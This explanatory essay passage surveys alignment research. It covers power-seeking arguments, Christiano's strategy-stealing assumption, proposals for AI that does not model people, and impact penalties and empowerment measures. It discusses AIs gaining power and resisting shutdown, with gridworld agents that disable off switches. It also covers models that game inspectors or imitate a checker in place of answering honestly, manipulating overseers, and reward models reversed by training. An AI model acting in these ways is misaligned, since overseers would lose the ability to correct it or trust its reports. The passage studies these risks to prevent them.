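Tarsney's account also gives an agent a reason to learn about people. Free information never reduces the set of lotteries available to an agent, because the agent can always ignore it. Information about what people want and how they behave is therefore useful for most goals. Gorman and Armstrong argued that learning preferences gives an AI power. Conversely, an AI that is trying to gain influence has a reason to learn about the people around it.

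Tarsney thinks arguments of this kind are most predictive for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive to an agent with almost any goal. In a world of many rivals, where even the strongest can't hope for that much power, pursuing power is risky and can require an agent to give up other things it values, such as a quiet private life. He also notes that one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. If everyone in a group of friends would accept whatever pizza any of them suggested, each has complete power over the order. Their power conflicts only when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

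### Useful power and dangerous power

An agent might never pursue influence, even if influence could help it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it, and both from the much stronger claim that many agents will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they were certain to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Thorstad argues that neither the theorems nor the usual informal arguments establish the strongest claim.

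One of his objections is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its rewards. Someone who helps an old woman across the road could, in theory, have had the opposite values and robbed her. If we also count blackmail and murder as options, most rearrangements of that person's values favour a crime. This doesn't make the person any more likely to commit one, because their values came from their upbringing and character rather than from chance. Training doesn't set an AI's goals at random either. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some rearrangements may be more likely than others.

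Thorstad also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If AIs would behave that way, designers could make them harmless by offering them a Dreamland. More plausibly, an intelligent agent would treat all of Dreamland as much the same as being switched off, in which case counting states doesn't reveal much about what it will do. An option matters to an agent only if the agent cares about the difference it makes, and that depends on its goals. The counting arguments are best read as a first guess about how an agent will behave when nothing else is known about it.

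Thorstad is also sceptical that training will produce badly misaligned goals, partly because language models understand instructions so well. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what people want, but much weaker evidence about what it would try to do, because a misaligned system could give the same answer.

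These objections matter less to someone who wants an AI to gain influence for its users. That plan depends only on the claim that influence helps with many goals, which Thorstad mostly does not challenge.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption applies this claim to competition over the long-run future. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape that future, a group of humans with a similar share of resources, such as computers, land and minerals, has an analogous strategy that would capture a similar amount of flexible influence.

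Suppose people with aligned AIs control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. If the people are divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, then by symmetry each group should expect to end up with the same share as the AI. Together, the people should expect to keep 99%. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, worked out this argument for games in which the players compete for a fixed total.

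The name comes from an older argument about two-player games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could mark any square, ignore that mark, and then follow the strategy as if playing second. If the strategy later required that square, the first player could mark any free square instead, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The argument fails in chess, where having to move can be a disadvantage.

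The game-theoretic argument is a proof, but Christiano only assumes that something similar holds in the real world, where many players act at the same time, start from different positions and can destroy what they are competing for. He expects an aligned AI to find a good strategy for its users with whatever methods an unaligned AI would have used, rather than by watching its rivals and copying them. The plan therefore depends on AIs that are both intent-aligned and as capable as their unaligned rivals.

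On this plan, an adviser would put its client in a strong position and ask later what the client wanted to do with it. The adviser wouldn't have to work out the client's deepest values. Christiano thought this was much better than having an AI estimate a person's values and then optimise for the estimate. He argued that even an AI that understood nothing about its user should do at least as well as one that looked for a strategy useful for many long-term goals.

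This approach has a drawback that follows from the theorems. If the same early moves serve most goals, an adviser building up money for its client will behave much like one building it up for itself. The client can check who controls the account, but can learn almost nothing about the adviser's motives from how skillfully it fills the account.

Dai pointed out that the assumption is really a goal for researchers to pursue. Pursuing it makes sense only if flexible influence would get people most of what they really want and the assumption isn't too hard to make true. Otherwise people would do better to prevent unaligned AIs from being built at all, for example through agreements between governments. Christiano said he had meant it as an assumption for the sake of argument, and agreed that the research goal needed a better name.

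### Where people and AIs are not symmetrical

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, starting with alignment itself, but still concluded it was mostly true. Some readers thought the list showed the assumption was mostly false. Several of the failures arise because human preferences are complicated, unsettled and easy to influence.

Goals that are easy to check have an advantage. Developers can check whether an AI has increased a client's account balance much more easily than whether it has left the client with choices they will be glad to have. They can therefore train an AI to make money more easily than to gain influence that suits a particular person. Organisations have the same problem, because managers can set targets for profit but not for what customers would want on reflection. Large groups also find it easier to coordinate around a simple goal than a complicated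 one.

People who put off deciding what they want also have to survive until they decide, so they must spend resources on food, air and defence against threats such as pandemics, which wouldn't hurt an AI. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can keep making them after everyone has died. People also have to keep their judgement intact. A client who avoids all outside contact may lose touch with the world, but one who stays in contact may meet an AI that persuades them to give their savings away. Christiano proposed a filter for manipulative messages to deal with this situation, but an assistant can't run it without a good model of the client.

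Some values are also easier to argue for than others. While people control a large share of resources, an AI benefits from having goals that sound attractive to them. A group with better but less persuasive values could lose supporters even if nobody lied.

Other failures have less to do with preferences. A group could threaten to destroy something valuable unless it got its way. A small group could let a larger one pay to reduce the risk of extinction and still benefit just as much. Christiano added that even after researchers solve alignment, people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

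People also spend some of their resources on the present, and an AI that cares only about the distant future doesn't have to. Christiano suggested counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. People who care less about the future would start with a smaller share, but the competition would then work the same way. If the people with 99% of resources spent a fifth of them on the present, their share of what remained would fall only to 98.8%.

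Dai thought this was too glib. People might realise on reflection that they should have cared much more about the long term, and by then much of the future's value could be gone. He also wasn't sure the disadvantage would occur only once. Suppose both sides' resources would grow by 5% a year, but people spend enough each year to reduce their own growth to 4%. Their share would still be about 97% after a century, but less than half after five.

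### Short-term preferences and long-run competition

Dai objected mainly to the kind of AI that Christiano wanted to build. Christiano had proposed corrigible AIs, which roughly means AIs that help people stay in control of them and correct them, and had said that such an AI would act on its user's short-term preferences. One candidate was a narrow value learner, which would learn the immediate goals behind a task, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without causing new ones. It could point out mistakes that the person would recognise, but it wouldn't pursue very different short-term goals to serve the person's long-term values better. An ambitious value learner would instead try to work out what the person wants overall and act on that.

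A narrow value learner needs to know much less about a person, so it appeals to anyone who wants to limit human models. Dai argued that it would lose to a less restricted AI, because people make many mistakes in pursuing their own goals, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that plans directly for the long term. Unaligned AIs would also look for mistakes to exploit. One such mistake is failing to understand a complex strategy, which would stop people from "stealing" it.

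Christiano replied that he meant a broader preference than starting a car company because cars are profitable, such as making money and staying in control of the company and its profits, or gaining flexible influence to use later. Narrow value learning was only one possible step in training. In his scheme, iterated distillation and amplification, a person works with AI helpers to make better judgements than they could alone. Developers then train a new AI to reproduce those judgements with less computation, and the process repeats. A narrow value learner can't exceed the person supervising it, but the AI that people finally used would learn from a system smarter than itself. Its judgement of which resources were worth having would reflect everything that unaligned AIs knew about them.

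Dai asked what would happen if the user didn't realise that some resource was valuable, such as a reputation or a technology that takes decades to develop. Christiano answered that if the user accepted that rivals were gathering more useful resources, the AI would serve the user better by gathering them too. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player may know that the program is taking better positions but be able to respond only by letting their own program make every move.

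Christiano's reply answers the charge that his AI could only use strategies its user would have thought of. In Dai's chess example, the player doesn't have to understand the winning moves, because their program can find them. But the player does have to be able to trust that the program is playing for them and that they can stop it, so much of the difficulty now lies in what "control" means.

### What the assistant still has to understand

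Christiano means both "control" and being well informed as the client would judge them on reflection. Suppose an adviser has spread a client's money across forty companies in nine countries. The adviser can ignore whether the client wants a house, but it needs a good idea of what the client, if they understood the arrangement, would say about the forty companies.

Another alignment researcher, Abram Demski, asked whether an AI that served short-term preferences would give people sweets and junk food, since they enjoy eating them and avoid them only because of the later effects. Christiano said he meant preferences about what happens in the near future, which people judge partly by its later consequences. Such an AI wouldn't hand out junk food, but it would also have to know which later consequences people care about.

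The table sets out what an adviser could put off learning under Christiano's plan.

| What the adviser might need to know | Can it wait? |
|---|---|
| Whether the client wants a house or early retirement | Yes, as long as cash serves both |
| Whether the client most wants to avoid a disaster or to win something big | Not if the adviser has to choose between insurance and a risky venture |
| Which costs the client would find unacceptable, such as owning a tobacco company | No, because the adviser could incur them while gaining influence |
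| What the client would count as staying in control | No |
| Which changes of mind the client would endorse | Not once other systems are trying to persuade the client |

Under this plan, the AI therefore doesn't need to know a person's final goals, but it still needs to know much of the rest of their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to those, though some may be easier to get right than final goals. People disagree much more about what makes a good life than about whether someone who can't withdraw their own money has lost control of it.

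Mistakes about control are also more dangerous. The client can correct an adviser that wrongly guesses they want a house before the money is gone, but may no longer be able to correct anything if the adviser has the wrong idea of control. Dai raised the case of an AI that resists a real attempt to switch it off because it believes that the person, on reflection, would let it keep running. Christiano thought people might want to insist on being able to correct an AI in every case, even if they would prefer something else on reflection. Otherwise, he relied on the AI's judgement, arguing that an AI that is well calibrated and understands people well enough to follow this debate should be right on average when it decides not to defer.

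This requires the AI to understand a lot early on, though the plan was supposed to leave most of that understanding for later. It also leads back to the problem of fully updated deference. Dai added that besides learning that people want to stay in control, the AI has to learn how they would want to reflect and whose reflection it should follow. He didn't think Christiano had shown that either of these was easy to learn.

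## The case for and against capable systems that do not model people

An AI that gathers influence for people has to understand early on what they would count as staying in control. Some researchers would rather avoid this difficulty by building capable AI that knows very little about people and using it for work such as chemistry or engineering. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI argued for this approach in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They wanted it pursued alongside research on AI that learns from people, and their main complaint was that hardly anyone was doing practical work on it. Most practical proposals for safe AI, including assistance games and iterated distillation and amplification, depend on human judgement from the start.

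### Inspectors the AI can predict

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a city that wants an AI to design its public transport. The developers aren't certain that the AI is safe, so they try it on data from an invented city and then from a much stranger one. Both times it produces a reasonable-looking design, with supporting arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust these results more if the AI had no model of people. If it models only transport, a design that looks good to the inspectors probably looks good because it is good. An AI that can also predict what inspectors approve of may have found a design that they would approve but that won't work.

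Suppose half of an AI's designs are good and the inspectors approve 90% of the good ones. The table compares an AI that has no information about the inspectors with one that has learned what they like and therefore gets more of its bad designs approved.

| | AI with no model of the inspectors | AI with a model of the inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Bad designs that inspectors approve | 10% | 60% |
| All designs that inspectors approve | 50% | 75% |
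| Approved designs that are good | 90% | 60% |

The AI with a model of the inspectors passes inspection more often, although its designs are no better. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this AI to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. The student's mark is weaker evidence of how well they know the subject than it would be if they had studied the subject itself.

Leaving out the human model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the inspectors reject a bad design, the developers will change the AI and try again, and after enough attempts they may end up with an AI whose mistakes the inspectors don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only when developers revise the AI, whereas an AI with a human model can aim for approval every time it compares two designs.

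An early experiment with RLHF produced a mild case of the problem. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 human judgements for each. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. But the model mostly copied whole sentences from the original. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the raters saved time by checking for copied text, which is usually accurate. Nobody had told the raters to penalise copying, and their approval could not reveal the problem because the model had learned to produce what they approved of.

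The argument is weaker when the city has a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Knowing what inspectors like won't help an AI pass a good simulation of the morning rush hour. Many important decisions have no such test, though, and somebody still has to judge whether the simulation is realistic.

### Bugs in a system that knows what people value

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that researchers might work out how to build a safe AI and then make an ordinary programming mistake when they implement it. The AI's behaviour would still depend on what it knows, but in a way that nobody intended. If the mistake left the AI pursuing some goal without limit, Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer an abstract goal, like solving puzzles, to human preferences with the sign reversed. Either could be a disaster, but an AI can aim for what people hate only if it knows what that is.

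Ziegler and colleagues made this mistake on a small scale. They were training a model to continue text in a positive tone, and subtracted a penalty when its writing drifted too far from natural language. While reorganising their code, they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the penalty, so the model kept writing fluently while being optimised for the lowest possible ratings. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

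Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, showed that a little extra training can reverse a modern reward model's preferences. Its developers had trained the model on 26 million comparisons, and it never preferred the harmful answer in the paper's main test. Puri and Prakash then trained it on 1,000 more pairs of answers to medical or financial questions, with the harmful answer marked as better. Afterwards it preferred the harmful answer 86% to 97% of the time in seven fields outside the extra training. When they instead used 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers and marked the politer one as better, it preferred the harmful answer in about 10% of the test pairs.

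The reversal showed up only weakly on a standard benchmark. The reversed models scored about 79, down from 84, but still scored higher than another leading reward model that nobody had tampered with. Their safety scores fell further, by 7 and 11 points. A developer who downloaded a reversed model and looked only at its overall score would probably have thought it was fine.

Puri and Prakash reversed the labels on purpose, so their experiment doesn't show how often a bug would reverse them. They also didn't use the reversed models to train a chatbot. The effect was weaker on broad questions, such as what someone should do when bored, where the models preferred the harmful answer 17% and 37% of the time. The experiment still supports Kumar and Garrabrant's concern. A model needs much the same knowledge to prefer sound advice as to prefer harmful advice, and a small amount of training can change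 which it prefers.

A bug could also lead an AI to use its knowledge of people to manipulate its overseers or hide its activities from them. Kumar and Garrabrant describe modelling people and manipulating them as close together in the space of possible designs, so a small error might turn a system that does the first into one that does the second. The AIs in the persuasion trials needed little information about individuals, but they had already learned from human writing what sorts of argument people find convincing. Kumar and Garrabrant would leave out this general knowledge.

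An AI that accurately represents people's values and cares about them also gives others something to threaten. A criminal could try to control a loyal adviser by threatening the client's family. An AI that cares only about proving theorems would have no reason to respond to such a threat.

Two further worries are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might be conscious and able to suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an AI's mistreatment of such a model "mind crime". And because people pursue goals, an AI built to predict them might develop parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant thought human modelling made this only slightly more likely.

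### What the AI would be good for

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is hard to see how people would use such an AI. Even if it could prove any theorem or build objects atom by atom, people would still have to decide what to do with these abilities, and giving them access to the AI wouldn't obviously lead to a future they wanted. This is close to Dai's worry about AI that gives people new powers faster than their moral judgement can adapt.

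An AI that can't work out what people mean would also need a precise description of each task. Explicit objectives usually leave out things that people care about, which is one reason researchers started having AI learn preferences. Under Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal, people would have to turn a vague request into a well-defined technical problem, either on their own or with tools that also don't model people.

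A task description can also reveal things about people. It is hard to specify a transport system, for example, without mentioning when passengers travel or how far they will walk. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them. And an AI might need to reproduce some human ways of thinking to do certain tasks well, and those skills could be hard to separate from information about what people want.

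Shah agreed with much of this reasoning but rejected the conclusion. In his reply, he treated the choice of what an AI should do as a matter of information, where each bit halves the number of possible behaviours. For example, an AI that has to find the one plan a city wants among 1,024 needs ten bits. If a rule against demolishing homes excludes three-quarters of the plans, it provides two bits and leaves 256. Shah argued that the most useful AI will be the one that receives the most bits about what people want and interprets them correctly. Such an AI would understand people very well, so it would have a human model whether or not its designers meant to give it one.

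He applied the same argument to the existing methods that Kumar and Garrabrant had listed as alternatives, such as penalties for side effects. He thought these methods seemed to need no human models only because researchers had argued that they were safe and had not yet tried to make them useful.

Shah's argument is strongest against a general assistant, which has to handle whatever its user asks. It is weaker against an AI with one technical job, because people can supply much of the information by choosing the job and deciding what counts as success. AlphaFold, for example, can predict a protein's shape without information about why anyone wants it. Some bits are also much more dangerous than others. Ten bits about how an inspector checks transport plans could help an AI a lot in deceiving that inspector, while the ten bits that pick out a plan would be of little use for this.

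Shah also doubted that anyone would settle for the less useful AI. He could see this happening if countries coordinated very strongly, or if one developer got so far ahead that it could use its AI to stop others from building dangerous ones. In the second case, the AI would have to help change the course of the world while unable to consider how society would react. People would have to make the plan themselves, and the AI would provide a new technology or some other narrow advantage. Shah thought this would be particularly difficult, though he admitted he was relying on intuition.

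### Which boundary overseers could police

Garrabrant and Shah discussed their disagreement in a conversation on 28 February 2021, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. By then Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed. He worried less that an AI that models people might suddenly start manipulating them, and more that its overseers couldn't tell whether it had by looking inside it.

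He thought that after perhaps twenty years of hard work, researchers might be able to tell whether an AI was thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether an AI was thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them. If so, overseers should forbid all thinking about people, because that is the only rule they could enforce. Shah was much more optimistic about oversight, but agreed that it gets harder when the intended behaviour is close to manipulation.

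Shah initially argued that how much an AI learns about people depends mostly on its task, and much less on the source of its training feedback. He thought developers could use iterated distillation and amplification to build an AI that excelled at physics but knew little about people, even though people would supervise it. Garrabrant replied that the supervision would carry information about the supervisors.

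Developers training an AI to design batteries could reward it according to how much charge a battery holds, which depends very little on human psychology. If they also read the AI's reasoning and rewarded steps that seemed sensible and honest, the AI would learn what people find sensible and honest. Shah accepted this point and said he hadn't appreciated it before. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might increase the information about people tenfold for a physics AI, but by only about 1% for a sales or marketing AI, which would need a detailed model of people anyway. He said he had made up the tenfold figure.

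Feedback on a science-only AI's reasoning is one of the main ways to keep that reasoning safe, but it also teaches the AI about people. Without that feedback, the AI would have to learn to reason by something like an evolutionary search, and might end up thinking in ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant accepted that this was a serious risk. He found it hard to say whether it was worse than the risk of undetectable manipulation, because he thought the two were so different in kind.

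Shah added that the answer would change as AI became more capable. He mostly accepted that a science-only AI somewhat smarter than people would be safer, because it would need to understand people to turn against them successfully. He was much more frightened of a far smarter one. If it had goals, it might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it. It could then learn about them very quickly and act before anyone noticed. Tarsney's result about free information supports the claim that it would have a reason to learn about people, since that knowledge is useful for most goals, but how fast it could learn is a guess.

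Garrabrant replied that he didn't want people to rely on science-only AI forever, since human values have to get into the future somehow. He offered a deliberately silly plan in which the AI turns Jupiter into a supercomputer and invents brain scanning, so that simulated people can do the rest of the work. His point was that a limited AI might provide technology that makes a safer approach possible.

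An audience member asked about AI that reasons about agents in general. Such an AI might not know that humans exist but still attack whatever agent was running it. Garrabrant and Shah would both have forbidden this kind of reasoning too. Garrabrant thought it was less dangerous than reasoning about humans, but he didn't know whether an AI could do anything very powerful without it.

The conversation didn't change either man's overall view. Garrabrant thought there was a moderate probability that AI without human models would be significantly easier to align. He saw a small but real chance that this would be enough to save the world, and because none of the alternatives satisfied him, he thought that chance justified investigating the approach. Shah had become slightly more interested but still wouldn't have put resources into it. He thought iterated distillation and amplification was more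 than a hundred times as likely to work. He did favour steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, though he saw this as mostly separate from technical research.

### A list of permitted minds

Before Kumar and Garrabrant wrote, Yudkowsky had described an AI of this kind in *Behaviorist genie*, a page on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment. A "genie" here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. The behaviorist genie can model minds, including those of other AIs and to some extent its own, only in ways on an approved list. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied behaviour without discussing what went on inside people's heads. Yudkowsky hoped the genie could still understand materials and machines extremely well, and Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests it might invent nanotechnology.

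He outlined two ways to build one. A genie that could modify itself would have to recognise when a problem was starting to involve minds, and switch to an approved model. A simpler genie would use fixed methods that its programmers understood, and would need people's approval before studying each new subject.

Both versions need a way to tell when the genie is modelling a person, which includes modelling anything that people partly affect, such as the price of copper, the traffic on a bridge or the level of a reservoir. Human approval would also be slow. Yudkowsky considered a genie that tried to open a new subject involving people once a second. If each request took a minute to check, sixty people would have to be working at any moment.

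The restriction might need an exception for the programmers, since the genie has to understand something about their intentions to follow instructions. Yudkowsky wanted its model of them to be too crude for psychological manipulation. The persuasion trials raise doubts about whether a model can be that crude and still be good enough for following instructions. Yudkowsky also expected the genie to need most of an ordinary genie's other safety measures, and thought the restriction would rule out several obvious ways of teaching an AI human values.

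In a comment on the page, Christiano said the idea was too unlikely to be worth thinking about until researchers ran out of more urgent problems. He would have been shocked if people had given up so much usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that was safe until it started thinking about people. He thought a developer who had one should conclude that it had a deep fault, which would probably cause trouble in some other way.

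Kumar and Garrabrant partly answer this with their argument about bugs. Nobody should knowingly run an AI with a fault like that. But developers can't rule out faults they haven't found, and a faulty AI has fewer ways to harm people if it knows less about them.

### Training on science alone

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), alignment researcher Evan Hubinger describes "STEM AI". Developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't thinking about anything else. The behaviorist genie, by contrast, restricts what an AI may think about while it is running.

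Information about people could reach the AI through its training problems, as Kumar and Garrabrant noted about puzzles. Scientific papers would reveal much more, since scientists write them to convince other people. So the AI would have to learn mainly from problems and measurements, without most of what scientists have written.

Hubinger was more concerned that the AI, even if it never considered anything outside its problems, could build another model that did. Developers could try to prevent the AI from containing any process that searches for ways to achieve a goal, or they could make sure that every such process pursued only its immediate task. He hoped that both would be easier if the AI did not model people, because an AI that models agents may be more likely to become one. But he thought that the best possible STEM AIs would probably have goals that conflicted with people's, so the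 design depends on preventing such goals from developing in practice.

Hubinger thought that STEM AI, by advancing fields such as protein folding or nanotechnology, might bring more economic benefit than any other form of advanced AI. It might also give its owners enough of a lead to spend time and money on aligning a more general system. However, STEM AI couldn't help with that work, because aligning an AI with people requires modeling them, and STEM AI's safety depends on not doing so. Hubinger warned that it might speed up technological progress, including progress toward more dangerous AI, without making that AI any more likely to be safe.

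Shah doubted that developers could train an AI to reason well about science in general this way, though he accepted AlphaFold as proof that it can work for particular problems. He expected that learning to reason from people would usually be the best approach because it would be so much easier. Developers of general-purpose models do mostly start with human writing, as he expected.

### Hiding people from the training process

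Christiano considered a more limited kind of ignorance in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). He wanted an AI that answers questions honestly, but worried that training might instead produce one that predicts what a human would say. Suppose an AI has noticed that a fund's manager is hiding losses, and a client asks whether their money is safe. An honest AI would say no, but an AI that predicts the answer of a human checker who has seen only the published accounts would say yes. If the checker is right about all the questions used in training, both AIs will get full marks, and developers won't know which one they have.

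An AI that already has a good model of people could use it to predict a human checker's answers, which may be easier than learning to report what it knows. Developers could therefore withhold details about people and the training process from the AI, hoping that honesty would then be easier to learn than predicting the checker.

Christiano thought some of this information would leak anyway. Anything people have made, such as a spreadsheet or a street map, reveals something about which concepts they find natural. An AI might combine such clues into a partial model of the checker and give answers somewhere between honest ones and predicted ones. He thought a moderate leak might be harmless but wasn't comfortable relying on that.

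Developers can't prevent the training questions from revealing information about people. To answer in terms people understand, an AI has to learn how its own model of the world corresponds to theirs. It learns this from the correct answers, which also reveal what people believe. It could then work out what the checker would conclude from the published accounts, even if its developers had told it nothing else about people.

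Developers would also have trouble checking whether the hiding had worked. A commenter on the post considered training a second AI to extract facts about people from the first, while training the first to prevent this. The test works for a random password, because the second AI can learn the password only from the first. But facts about people are much the same everywhere, so the second AI might learn them on its own, and its success would not be evidence that the first AI knew them. If developers gave the second AI too little time or computing power to do that, the first might be able to disguise its knowledge.

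Christiano objected in general to methods that depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from an AI that keeps getting better at working things out. He compared this to "security through obscurity", or protecting a system by hiding how it works. He preferred methods that would still be safe if the AI understood both people and its own training. One possibility was to have other AIs take part in the training, so that the process became too complicated for the AI to predict as it improved. He said he might return to hiding information if everything else failed, but he wasn't "nearly that desperate yet".

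It would be harder to hide information from models trained that way, though developers can also try to remove selected knowledge after training. They would then have to find out whether the model had lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it.

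## Helping people without inferring their preferences

Developers who can't keep knowledge of people out of an AI can still give it a goal that doesn't refer to anyone's preferences. They can penalise the AI for changing what it is able to do, so that its mistakes can still be corrected, or reward it for giving people more control over what happens. Both goals are defined in terms of influence, so in principle an assistant could serve a client without working out whether the client wants a house or early retirement.

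### Limiting what the machine changes

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty called attainable utility preservation. Designers often give an agent the wrong reward function and correct it later, but the correction doesn't help if the agent has already done irreversible damage. The agent therefore tracks several auxiliary reward functions, which represent other goals it might have had. The penalty applies whenever an action changes how well the agent could pursue those goals.

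Let Q_i(s,a) be the most reward the agent could collect under auxiliary function i if it takes action a in situation s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing for one step. Then:

Penalty(s,a) = Σ |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|

Agent's reward = R(s,a) − λ × Penalty(s,a) / Σ Q_i(s,∅)

R is the reward for the task, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The division keeps the scale of the auxiliary rewards from affecting the penalty.

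Suppose an agent stands on the second square of a five-square corridor, with a crate on the third. It can push the crate but not pull it, so it can't undo a push to the right. Each auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step on which its condition holds, starting with the state after the first action. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Step left | Push right |
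|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on square 1 | 9 | 10 | 8.1 |
| Crate on square 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Crate on square 5 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 9 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1.81 | 11.8 |
| Penalty divided by 27.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.44 |

The penalty for pushing the crate is more than six times the penalty for stepping left, mostly because the crate can never return to square 3. Nobody has to tell the agent that moving the crate would be a bad side effect.

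Turner and colleagues tested agents in five small gridworlds. For the auxiliary goals, they used 30 randomly generated reward functions, each of which gave every possible arrangement of the grid a number between 0 and 1, though five functions turned out to be enough. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch, while an agent with the full penalty did none of these things. The penalised agent also passed two tests for perverse behaviour that a badly designed penalty can cause.

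The details of the penalty mattered a lot. An agent penalised only for losing abilities disabled its off switch, because an agent that expects to be shut down can pursue almost any goal better with the switch disabled. A version that looked just one step ahead also failed, because an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch on the next step. With the discounting used in the experiments and one auxiliary goal, staying switched on, the penalty for disabling the switch would be 1 under that version, but 250 if the comparison were with actual shutdown. Another agent was penalised for differences between the world and how it would have been if the agent had never acted. It rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back so that it would break.

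Because the penalty covers gains in ability, it conflicts with Christiano's plan of gathering flexible influence first. An adviser under this penalty would tend to avoid growing a client's savings in an account it controlled, since the money would let it do more. Designers can lower λ until the adviser becomes useful, but they need some other way to judge when it has become dangerous.

### Which effects people care about

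Armstrong has argued that no general limit on impact can make a powerful AI safe unless the AI also knows what people value. Any AI that acts will affect the world, and people don't judge effects by their physical size. Suppose an AI calculates that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing everyone would displace far less mass than that shift, so an AI that minimised total displacement might rebalance the Earth even if doing so killed everyone.

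The gridworld results don't answer this objection. The crate affected the penalty because the description of the grid included the crate's position and very little else. A description of the real world could include every planet and every gust of wind. Random goals defined over all of that would mostly concern things nobody cares about, so somebody would have to choose what to include in the description.

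Other researchers replied that the AI can ask the person. If two plans would both lead to an unfamiliar world, a good personal assistant would describe them, explain the likely consequences and let the person choose. If the person's answer depended on the order of the questions, the assistant could ask how they wanted to be asked. This takes some knowledge of human values, but far less than a complete account of them.

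An assistant can't ask about everything, though. In one example from the discussion, a person wants an apple to fall off a table. The AI can see that running a fan would do it, but also that the moving air would eventually steer a hurricane. A human assistant would turn on the fan and leave the weather to chance. The AI has to know that it should ask about the hurricane, and also which large changes people would mostly not care about, such as Armstrong's example of the same weather arriving six days late.

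If an AI asks people, it needs only a rough sense of what they would object to. Armstrong thinks even this requires so much knowledge of acceptable trade-offs that the AI might as well learn the rest of people's preferences. His critics think an AI could learn what most people find uncontroversial by watching many videos, without learning any one person's peculiarities. The critics seem right about familiar tasks, because there are many examples of what people accept. Their argument has less support when an AI can do things nobody has done before.

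### Measuring a person's control

Empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions determine what happens later. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 using mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ given A)

Here, A is the person's action, S′ is the later state of the world and H is entropy. Empowerment is the highest value of I that the person could achieve by varying how they choose their actions. If a banking app has four buttons that reliably send money to four different accounts, the client has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the buttons send money to the same account, the client has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and if none of the buttons works, the client has zero bits.

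An assistant can try to raise this number without knowing which account the client prefers. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, built assistants that do this because inferring someone's goal can fail when the assistant has the wrong model of them. Empowerment is slow to compute, so they instead simulated random moves by the person and measured how widely the end points varied. In one task, a person crosses a grid towards a goal while the assistant moves obstacles. They also tested the method with real users, which they believed nobody had done successfully before. The method couldn't outperform an assistant that already knew the person's goal.

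*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) defines effective empowerment by replacing the random moves with the person's actual behaviour. A client who presses the first button 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has only 0.24 bits of effective empowerment, although all four buttons still work.

To estimate it, Myers and colleagues trained neural networks to predict later states, with and without the person's current action as an input. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the two predictions. For example, if turning left makes a cook four times as likely to be at the stove soon, that turn carries 2 bits of information about the outcome.

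On the grid with two obstacles, the new method eventually did as well as Du and colleagues' older one. With more obstacles, the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random, while the new one kept working. Myers and colleagues also tested the new method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate people. The table shows the average scores in three kitchens.

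| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
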